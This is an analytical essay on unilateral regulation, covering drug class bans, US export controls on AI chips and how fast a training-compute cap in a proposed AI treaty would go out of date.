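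National legislators tried several ways to ban whole classes of drugs. Some laws cover every drug made by adding certain groups of atoms to a specified core structure. These laws are precise, but chemists can avoid them by starting from another core. A US law of 1986 covers substances "substantially similar" to a banned drug, so prosecutors may have to argue about chemistry before a jury. In August 2010 Ireland banned the sale of all substances with a psychoactive effect, except familiar ones such as alcohol and tobacco. Britain adopted a similar law in 2016.

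Within months the laws had closed most of Ireland's roughly one hundred "head shops", which had sold these drugs openly. Open retail sale largely ended in Britain too. But offences could be hard to prove. In 2017 two British trials over nitrous oxide collapsed because the gas has medical uses and might have been exempt, though an appeal court later rejected that argument. Much of the trade in synthetic cannabinoids moved to street dealers, and use remained a serious problem among prisoners and homeless people.

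Such a ban also does little about laboratories abroad. China, a major source of illicit fentanyl, controlled all fentanyl-type drugs in May 2019 after US pressure. Direct shipments to the United States fell sharply, but Chinese suppliers turned to selling ingredients to producers in Mexico. An unrelated family of opioids, the nitazenes, later spread in several countries.

No government retaliated against the class bans. The UN conventions expressly allow stricter national measures, and no legitimate foreign industry lost money. But the international lists still mainly name individual substances. A government can pass a sweeping ban and write exemptions for its own medicines and foods, whereas agreeing on exemptions for the whole world would be much harder.

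### When others copied and when they retaliated

| Misfit | Who acted first | How others responded | Common rule | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule on offshore oil | United States, 1945 | Many coastal states copied, and some claimed much more | Convention of 1958, in force 1964 | 13 to adoption, 19 to effect |
| No agreed rules for deep-sea mining | United States, 1980 | Industrial states copied; many developing states objected | UNCLOS, as revised in 1994, but no code for commercial mining | 14 to the revision; no mining code after 46 |
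| Slow access to evidence abroad | United States, 2018 | Britain and Australia signed agreements, the EU wrote its own law, China blocked disclosure | Only bilateral and regional | 4 to the first agreement in force |
| Tax rules that require a local office | France, 2019 (India in part, 2016) | Several states copied; the United States threatened tariffs | Deal of 2021, whose part on digital companies never took effect | 2 to the deal; none in force after 7 |
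| Drug lists that name single substances | Ireland, 2010, for a ban by effect | Britain and others copied | None | None after 16 |

States copied a measure most readily when it benefited them and did little harm to anyone powerful. Truman's reasoning gave every coastal state a claim to its continental shelf, and a class ban let every government close the shops in its own towns. Digital services taxes also spread, because many countries had users and few had large technology companies, but the money came from identifiable firms in one very powerful country, the United States. It retaliated over the tax, although it had itself acted unilaterally at sea and on data.

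Control of territory made the American claim to the continental shelf easier to sustain. A company can hardly run an oil platform off Texas without using Texan ports, so foreign recognition made little practical difference. The nodules lie far out in the Pacific, and anyone who mines them needs ships, smelters and buyers, some of them in countries that may refuse to recognize the title.

Market power worked differently in the evidence and tax disputes. The United States had jurisdiction over the companies that held the data, so it could offer access to governments that accepted its terms. France controlled access to French customers, so it could make the companies pay its tax, but it could not protect French exporters from American tariffs. Export controls on AI chips similarly depend on power over supply, and the EU AI Act depends on the value of the European market.

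### A spur to agreement or a drain on it

Governments have long acted alone where treaties were weak. Boisson de Chazournes (2003) recalls that the lawyer Richard Bilder had found many unilateral environmental measures by the early 1970s. Daniel Bodansky, writing in the European Journal of International Law (2000), argued that such measures can sometimes start an international regime. Effective joint action is often impossible, so the alternative may be inaction. He therefore thought it better to judge each measure by whether it advances the desired ends than to condemn them all.

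Hakimi (2014) goes further in *Unfriendly Unilateralism*, arguing that even unlawful action can be good for international law. Formal lawmaking needs the consent of states that may prefer to be left alone, and a rule that nobody can update eventually stops mattering. Truman's proclamation is her example of a state modelling a new rule for others to adopt. A state can also press another to accept a rule that neither yet follows. Canada did this in fishing disputes, acting only after the responsible bodies had broken down and without dictating its own share of the catch. Hakimi contrasts this with earlier American use of Section 301 (the law later used against France), which left the impression that the United States wanted to impose its preferred rules.

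This contrast fits the tax dispute fairly well. France could plausibly claim that it was forcing a stalled negotiation forward, and a deal followed a little over two years later. But the part that mattered most to France required the consent of the United States, and neither the taxes nor the deal gave the United States enough reason to agree. Hakimi accepts that one state cannot make law alone, and that a powerful state pursuing a purely national agenda may win a dispute without producing a stable rule.

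Other writers think unilateral measures use up the goodwill that agreements need. Andrew Jones argued that American trade barriers adopted for environmental reasons could harm comprehensive agreements on global problems, and should be reserved for conduct that blatantly and dangerously disregards a widely accepted norm. Bohnert (2025) argues in *Toxic Unilateralism* that the EU's trade-related measures polarize global trade. Unilateral action can also obstruct agreement because a government that already has what it wants under its own law has much less reason to bargain. American companies that could mine the seabed under American licences, for instance, would have little reason to press the Senate to accept the ISA.

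The historical record probably makes the more optimistic view look stronger than it is, because lawyers remember Truman's claim for having been copied and textbooks tend to drop claims that nobody copied. Offshore drilling was also spreading so quickly that states might well have agreed on a rule for the continental shelf without him, though perhaps later and in a different form.

A state that acts alone can also create domestic support for a common rule when its own companies bear the burden. In 1977 the United States prohibited its companies from bribing foreign officials. The companies complained that foreign competitors could still pay bribes, and the US government pressed for an international ban, which the OECD countries adopted twenty years later. *Channeling Unilateralism* (2015), which examines bribery and drug trafficking, suggests that unilateral enforcement can also improve compliance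 with such treaties once they exist. Digital services taxes did not create similar domestic support for a common rule because they fell mainly on foreign companies, whose government wanted the taxes abolished.

Hakimi cites the lawyer Michael Reisman's test, under which acting alone becomes more suspect as effective formal procedures become available. Truman's action in 1945 was defensible by that standard because no international body existed to allocate the shelf. American seabed licensing is harder to defend because the ISA exists and nearly every other maritime power belongs to it. But its members have not finished a mining code more than thirty years after the convention took effect, so the United States can argue that the available procedure is not effective.

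## Export controls on AI chips

Developers train frontier models on specialised chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs and TSMC manufactures in Taiwan. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced of these chips to China, and for most of that time it has refused applications by default. It acted alone because the control lists it shared with other exporting countries did not cover the exports it wanted to stop. The American rules are stricter than those lists, but they do not limit what American companies may train, so they affect who builds frontier AI much more than how advanced it becomes.

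### What the common lists missed

The Wassenaar lists covered powerful computers, but rated them by how fast they did arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, the high-precision format that scientists use to simulate weather or nuclear explosions. AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but much faster to process. A chip could therefore be outstanding for AI and still score modestly on Wassenaar's scale.

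The main obstacle to a better measure under Wassenaar was probably the arrangement's founding terms rather than Russia's ability to block it under the consensus rule. Under those terms, the arrangement will not be directed against any state and will not impede genuine civilian trade. The United States wanted to hold back one country's AI and chipmaking industries, including companies with mostly civilian customers. Even if Russia had left, the other members would probably not all have agreed to that. In its timeline, the chip industry association SEMI (2026) treats Wassenaar as the baseline and then lists six rounds of American rules between October 2022 and January 2025.

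### Chips designed around the limits

The Commerce Department released the first of these rules on 7 October 2022. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip reached both of two limits. The first was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992. The second limit was an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and it matters because the thousands of chips that train a large model together must constantly share results.

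The rule reached beyond American exports. Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022) describes new *foreign direct product rules*, under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with its technology. TSMC uses American machines, so a Chinese designer could not avoid the controls by ordering an equivalent chip from Taiwan. The rule also barred Americans anywhere from helping Chinese factories make certain advanced chips.

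Nvidia announced the A800 a month later. It did arithmetic as fast as the A100 but had a slower interconnect, at 400 gigabytes per second. A chip needed a licence only if it reached the limits for both arithmetic and interconnect speed, so Nvidia could sell the A800 without one. The H800 was a similar version of the much faster H100. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and partly made up for the slower connections by reserving some of each chip's processors to manage the traffic.

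In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed this gap with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new rule dropped interconnect speed, so a score of 4,800 was enough on its own to require a licence. It also added *performance density*, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have split a forbidden chip into several small ones, each under 4,800, and packaged them together. A dense chip needed a licence if it scored 1,600 or more. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) also describes a "gray zone" of weaker chips that companies had to report to the government before exporting.

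Nvidia then designed the H20. It scored 2,368, when the grey zone for a chip of its density began at 2,400.

| Chip | Arithmetic score | Interconnect (GB per second) | Licence for China under the 2022 rule | Licence for China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
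| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No |

The H20 was far slower than the H100 at arithmetic but had faster memory. Memory speed often determines how quickly a trained model can answer questions. Answering questions became a more important use of chips from late 2024, when developers began releasing models that compute for longer before answering. The 2023 rule had corrected the measure of chip performance only for training.

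When a technical limit is published, designers know exactly what they may sell, and a company with a large market at stake will build the best product the limit allows. The United States could at least revise its limits after a year without other countries' consent. Companies would design to a fixed limit in an international agreement in the same way, and that limit would usually take longer to correct.

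### Partners with matching rules

Chinese companies could still try to make their own AI chips, but they needed foreign machines to do it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and Japanese companies make other essential equipment. American toolmakers complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals that could still supply China.

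The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect in July and the Dutch controls on certain lithography machines in September, nine and eleven months after the American rule. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China as the target. Chinese chipmakers used the interval to stock up on equipment, and in the third quarter of 2023 China accounted for almost half of ASML's machine sales. The United States widened its own equipment list in October. Mondaq's article on the 2023 rules calls this an apparent attempt to match the Dutch and Japanese restrictions.

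In September 2024 the United States gave other governments an incentive to match its new controls on certain quantum computers, chipmaking tools and 3D printing equipment by letting exporters ship these items without individual licences to countries with equivalent rules. Expeditors' *BIS Adds New Controls on Advanced Technologies* (2024) describes this as a framework for harmonizing controls with those of international partners. It gave the United States some of the coordination that Wassenaar could no longer provide, because a country could join by changing its own law and no member could block the others. In December another US rule extended US authority over foreign-made chipmaking equipment but exempted countries with suitable controls of their own, so a government could avoid this US control over its companies' exports by regulating them itself.

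U.S. lawmakers still think allies' export controls leave gaps. In November 2026, Global News reported in *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* that Senate bills would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was much more ambitious. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three groups:

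- The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and ten EU members, had almost unrestricted access.
- China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes had none.
- Dozens of others had national quotas. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) names India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates among them, and compares the scheme to Allied rationing in the First World War.

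Small orders were exempt up to a combined score of 26.9 million a year for each recipient, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s. A cloud company could obtain a general authorization to build data centres abroad, but had to keep at least 75 per cent of its controlled chips in the United States and partner countries.

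Friendly governments had reason to object to the rule, which put EU members in different groups and placed Israel and India in the second. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) notes that the older controls on China remained and that the government did not say what would replace the rule.

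The United States has found partners most easily for controls that need only a few countries to cooperate. Three countries make most of the equipment for advanced chips, so an understanding among their governments could have a large effect. By contrast, a worldwide chip quota affected every country that wanted to build data centres, and most of them had little to gain from it.

### The price of a licence

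In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and commitments. In July the government said it would grant the licences. In August Trump announced that Nvidia would give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales. By then the Chinese authorities had summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20 and were discouraging companies from buying it.

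In December Trump went further and offered to let China buy the H200 in return for a 25 per cent share of the sales revenue. The H200 has the same arithmetic score as the H100, which is more than three times the limit of 4,800 and almost seven times the score of the H20, a chip his government had blocked eight months earlier. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 kept the limit but replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and weaker chips with case-by-case review. The exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply, that production for China will not divert factory capacity from better chips, and that the recipient has adequate security. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips.

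The US government had in effect begun to replace a fixed limit with a moving one. Trump suggested in November 2026 that Nvidia could sell China its newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. A limit set as a lag behind the best chip does not go out of date as a fixed number does. But China would never accept such a limit in a treaty, because it would make China's inferiority permanent. Companies also cannot plan around a lag that one president can change.

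### China's minerals

China refines most of the world's gallium, germanium and rare earths, which manufacturers need for chips, magnets and many weapons. In July 2023, nine months after the first American chip rule, it announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences. In December 2024, one day after Washington published new chip controls, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

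The largest clash came in autumn 2025. At the end of September the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business in which they owned at least half. On 9 October China announced rare earth controls that would cover foreign-made goods containing even tiny amounts of Chinese material, much as the American rules cover foreign-made chips. Trump threatened to add a 100 per cent tariff. Three weeks later the two governments agreed to a truce in which China suspended the October controls and the mineral ban, and the United States suspended its September rule. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) stayed that rule from 10 November, after about six weeks in force.

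PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* reports that the United States has since extended the suspension, and CNA says the trade truce now runs to 10 January 2027. China's suspension of the mineral ban was due to expire in late November 2026, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

Trading the affiliates rule for rare earths may have been a good deal, since American factories needed the material immediately and the rule's benefits were uncertain. But the trade showed China that retaliation works. It also made it harder for Washington to argue that its controls were necessary for security, the same argument it was using to ask Dutch and Japanese companies to give up sales.

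### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip can rent time on one in another country. The 2023 rule covered exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not specify whether renting counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips. The practice was publicly known by January 2025, when the analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies, and that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years.

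On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips, though WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the date as 15 November. The official notice is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Federal Register document 2026-23529). According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and formally abolished the Diffusion Rule, including its control on the weights (trained parameters) of advanced models.

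Under the new rule, anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if the centre gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries such as Russia and Iran, access to computing power with a combined score above 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The figures are compatible because one of those newer chips, the Blackwell B200, scores about 36,000, more than twice as much as an H200. DeepSeek's training run for V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, so 750 H100 or H200 chips would need about five months to train the model at the same speed per chip.

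The limit applies to each data centre, or to several together if they share work as one. A Chinese company could apparently still rent smaller amounts at many unconnected sites. That would be enough to answer users' questions, but if the company trained one large model across the sites, the limit would apply to them together.

The rule also applies to chips already abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the owner of a foreign data centre needs a US licence to take on a Chinese customer above the limit. Existing suppliers have 90 days to obtain one. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whatever their use, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier reports monthly.

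It is uncertain whether the Commerce Department has the power to do all this. WilmerHale points out that the department had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls, and had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act to change that. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it is not yet law. The department now says its 2023 rule covered renting all along, which would make many past contracts violations. Like Sofaer's reading of the ABM Treaty, the department's reading stretches an old text to cover a technology its drafters did not clearly address, though here the state is widening a restriction on others.

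The United States needed no other government's consent to close the gap, but it stayed open for three years, which shows that domestic interests can delay unilateral action. Companies were earning money from the rentals, the law was unclear, and the administration wanted good relations with Beijing. Global News reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with China. The rule followed days of public dispute over Megaspeed, and the Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it.

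### Pax Silica

On 15 November 2026, the day before the Commerce Department released its rule, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American initiative that began in December 2025 and covers AI supply chains from minerals and energy to chips and data centres (Evertiq, *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains*, 2026).

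The declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), states a common understanding that sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure need protection. It proposes five working groups and refers to cooperation in enforcing the participants' "respective policies", so each government keeps its own rules. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to sign the following week.

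More governments have come to Pax Silica for investment than have signed up for security. A summit in June drew over 30, including observers. NewsX's *US announces PaxPass to streamline the movement of critical AI goods* quotes the American official in charge, Jacob Helberg, telling them not to approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Membership does not exempt a country from American controls. Singapore appeared on the list of five countries with a high risk of diversion a day after it signed the declaration, and the new rule sets a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates. The coalition therefore looks more like a group of suppliers and customers around one powerful state than a replacement for Wassenaar, whose members at least agree on a list of goods to control.

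China objected to both measures but has so far taken no action. Its foreign ministry said it opposed closed, exclusive groupings (VOA, 2026) and called the chip rule economic coercion. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, as planned. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported no new agreement on chips or rare earths. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told NDTV that Beijing blames the latest curbs on divisions within the administration and so has reason to protect its relationship with Trump. China also has more to lose from retaliation while the truce lasts.

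### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

Some of the best evidence that the controls slowed Chinese developers comes from the developers themselves. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. In its December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek wrote that the model had narrower world knowledge than its leading rivals because it was trained with less compute. A month later Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the top American ones within three to five years at 20 per cent at most. He also said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power. Chinese companies may exaggerate the shortage because they want access to foreign chips, but they gain little by publicizing their own models' weaknesses.

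Chinese chips have not quickly filled the gap left by export controls. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than the millions Nvidia produces. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's for training.

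Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had halved Nvidia's share of the Chinese market and spurred its Chinese competitors. Nvidia had an interest in saying so, but China's discouragement of H20 purchases lends the argument some support, since a government desperate for chips would be unlikely to reject them. Many people also concluded that the controls had not worked when DeepSeek's R1 model came close to the best American models in January 2025. However, R1 was built on V3, which DeepSeek had trained on H800s, chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that the 2022 limit was badly drawn than of what a tight control would do.

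Scarcity may also have pushed Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently. These gains help China less than they seem to, because DeepSeek publishes its methods and American companies can apply them to far more chips.

Epoch AI estimated around the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without controls, since American companies also had more money and an earlier start. Smuggling makes the effect of the controls even harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. If that figure is right, the number of chips smuggled in 2024 was comparable to Huawei's entire output in 2025.

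The growth of data centres in Southeast Asia suggests that the controls made Chinese developers go to considerable trouble to get chips they could not easily replace at home. It also means some of the training the United States wanted to prevent took place in Malaysia, on chips Nvidia had sold legally.

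## How fast a limit on training compute goes out of date

The first American limits on chip exports became much less effective when Nvidia designed chips to fit under them. A cap on training compute would become less effective even if nobody tried to get around it, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Estimates of how much the required compute falls each year range from a factor of about 3 to a factor of 60.

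### The arithmetic

The earlier example of a cap that loosens at 3x a year works for any rate. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a cap of C FLOP is g<sup>*t*</sup> times too loose after *t* years, and the parties would have to lower it to C / g<sup>*t*</sup> to hold capability constant. The cap becomes ten times too loose after

*t* = ln 10 / ln g

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 3x a year, that takes 2.1 years.

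*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on training compute. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Under the draft agreement, authorities would also have to approve and monitor any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The table applies four estimates of g to the proposed cap. Its last column uses a period of 14 months, which is how long the ozone treaty's parties twice took to adjust a limit.

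| Efficiency gain per year | Years until the cap is ten times too loose | Cap needed after two years, starting from 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Loosening during a 14-month update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 3.6 times |
| 6x | 1.3 | 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 8 times |
| 16x | 0.8 | 3.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 25 times |
| 60x | 0.6 | 2.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 119 times |

If the cap had to fall 3x a year, a treaty with an update procedure as quick as the ozone treaty's could roughly keep up, provided the parties began each revision as soon as the last one took effect. At 16x a year, the treaty would fall behind, and the cap would have to drop below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP within two years. The draft doesn't monitor training below that level, so the parties would have to extend their inspections as well as lower the cap.

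### Where the estimates come from

The figure of 3x comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8x reduction each year. Their 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months corresponds to annual reductions of 5.3x to 1.8x. They studied only *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, so their estimate omits gains from later training to follow instructions or to reason.

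Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 standard tests. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the effect of more compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. Models in the same family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute, so comparing them gives k. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6, each year. The result is very sensitive to k, which the researchers could estimate only from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Taken separately, those gave 5x, 4x and 20x, and the full range of uncertainty ran from 1x, meaning no progress, to 50x.

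The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses a simpler method. For each level of test score, it draws a line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. For models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to reach a given score fell by 16x a year on the median line and by almost 60x a year on a weighted average. One of Alibaba's Qwen models scored better than another released seven and a half months earlier and used about a tenth of the compute, which is a pace of around 40x a year.

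Some of these lines rest on only two or three models, and they give anything from 2x to 30,000x a year. In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic also objected that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the tests, and that many compute for longer before answering. Both would make their training look more efficient than it was. The critic still forecast a fall of about 13x over the following year, on the author's measure. The author's overall estimate was 20x, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 200x.

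The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI measured *catch-up*, the fall in the compute needed to repeat something a model can already do. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know the capability is possible and can train on the stronger model's outputs. MIRI included models trained on stronger models' outputs, while Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded the ones they knew of.

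Catch-up is the more relevant measure for a cap set far below existing models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI cap. Developers who obeyed the cap would match the models from those runs after 4.2 years at 3x a year, or 1.7 years at 16x. Their progress would probably slow as they got closer, because the cap would also stop anyone from training a stronger model to learn from.

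Better data may account for much of the gain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that at 10x a year, efficiency would have improved a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two models have fairly similar designs. Its author, who also worked on the 3x estimate, now guesses 10x a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 50x. Negotiators therefore have no number they could safely write into an automatic schedule. If they lowered the cap by 3x a year and the true rate was 16x, the cap would be 28 times too loose after two years. The opposite mistake would make it 28 times too strict.

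### What a training cap leaves out

Even a cap that fell at the right speed would miss some ways of making a model more capable, such as letting the finished model compute for longer on each question. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models, which do this, gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from roughly 10 times more training compute. On those tests, a model trained at a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could perform like an ordinary one trained with 10<sup>25</sup>. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that dangerous amounts of this computing might need large clusters that inspectors already monitor. This is less reassuring for tasks that cost little to run. The MIRI post cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each.

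Developers can also train an existing model further. Epoch AI lists research in which a single technique applied after pre-training usually improved a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would have. If a treaty counted each run separately, a developer could keep training a finished model in runs that each stayed just under the cap. Counting all the compute ever used to train a model would prevent this, but it would also forbid further training of every existing model above the cap, including training meant to make it safer.

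A third route is *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with about 3 per cent of its training compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that distillation and better algorithms can improve models without taking them over a regulatory threshold. Distillation alone does not make the small model more capable than the larger one, so under a cap it would mainly make existing capabilities cheap and widespread.

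Efficiency gains also make small groups of chips more dangerous. The MIRI draft would allow up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored sites. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 16 of them running at 40 per cent of that speed would need five years to complete 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, they could train an equally capable model in six months. Lowering the cap on training compute would not help, because nobody would be monitoring those chips, so the parties would also have to reduce the permitted cluster size.

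Developers may also learn to spread one training run across many small clusters. Barnett considers several countermeasures, including limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Each would make the agreement more intrusive, and a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

A training cap also does not limit how many chips a country owns. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which computing capacity doubles every six months. If a country six months behind secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need a year to catch up. After two years, it would need less than six months, which leaves the leader much less time to respond. The figures are illustrative, but the catch-up time would shrink even without better algorithms.

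### Whether a cap would slow its own decay

The arithmetic holds only if efficiency keeps improving at the same rate after the cap takes effect. Improvement might slow, because researchers need compute to find and test new methods, and some methods improve efficiency only in large training runs.

The strongest evidence for a slowdown comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale.

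Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they estimated that efficiency had improved 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1x a year. The move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data accounted for 88 per cent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. For models trained with only 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the gain over about a decade could be as little as 20-fold, or roughly 1.35x a year. At that rate, a cap would take almost eight years to become ten times too loose.

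Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, "may substantially slow" algorithmic progress. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how far this could go in an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. If a treaty fixed T, capability would eventually stop rising, and the cap would never need lowering after that.

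That is probably too optimistic for a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The 2023 scale in the extrapolation was 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, so developers at the cap would have 77 times as much compute and would keep all the gains that Gundlach and colleagues describe. The experiments were also very small, and Epoch AI is wary of extrapolating from them across several orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another explanation for the pattern, which is that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because their runs were getting larger. A cap would give them reason to look for methods that work well in small runs.

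Finding a method can also take far less compute than using it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute the original experiments used. About half of the innovations would still have been possible if each project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. The experiments that introduced the Transformer took 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, 1/25,000 of the MIRI cap.

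These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. The later tests may matter a great deal. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a member of a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Barnett also found that the compute used per innovation was growing 2.5x a year. On that trend, the median project that uses a significant amount of compute would need 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by 2028. A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on a whole project might then slow research, but a cap on each training run would slow it less, since researchers could split the work across many runs.

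A cap on runs would therefore probably reduce g without bringing it close to 1. Barnett's later paper concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would likely have to restrict some research as well. Research restrictions are much harder to verify than chip use, because a state would have to show that it had no secret research programme.

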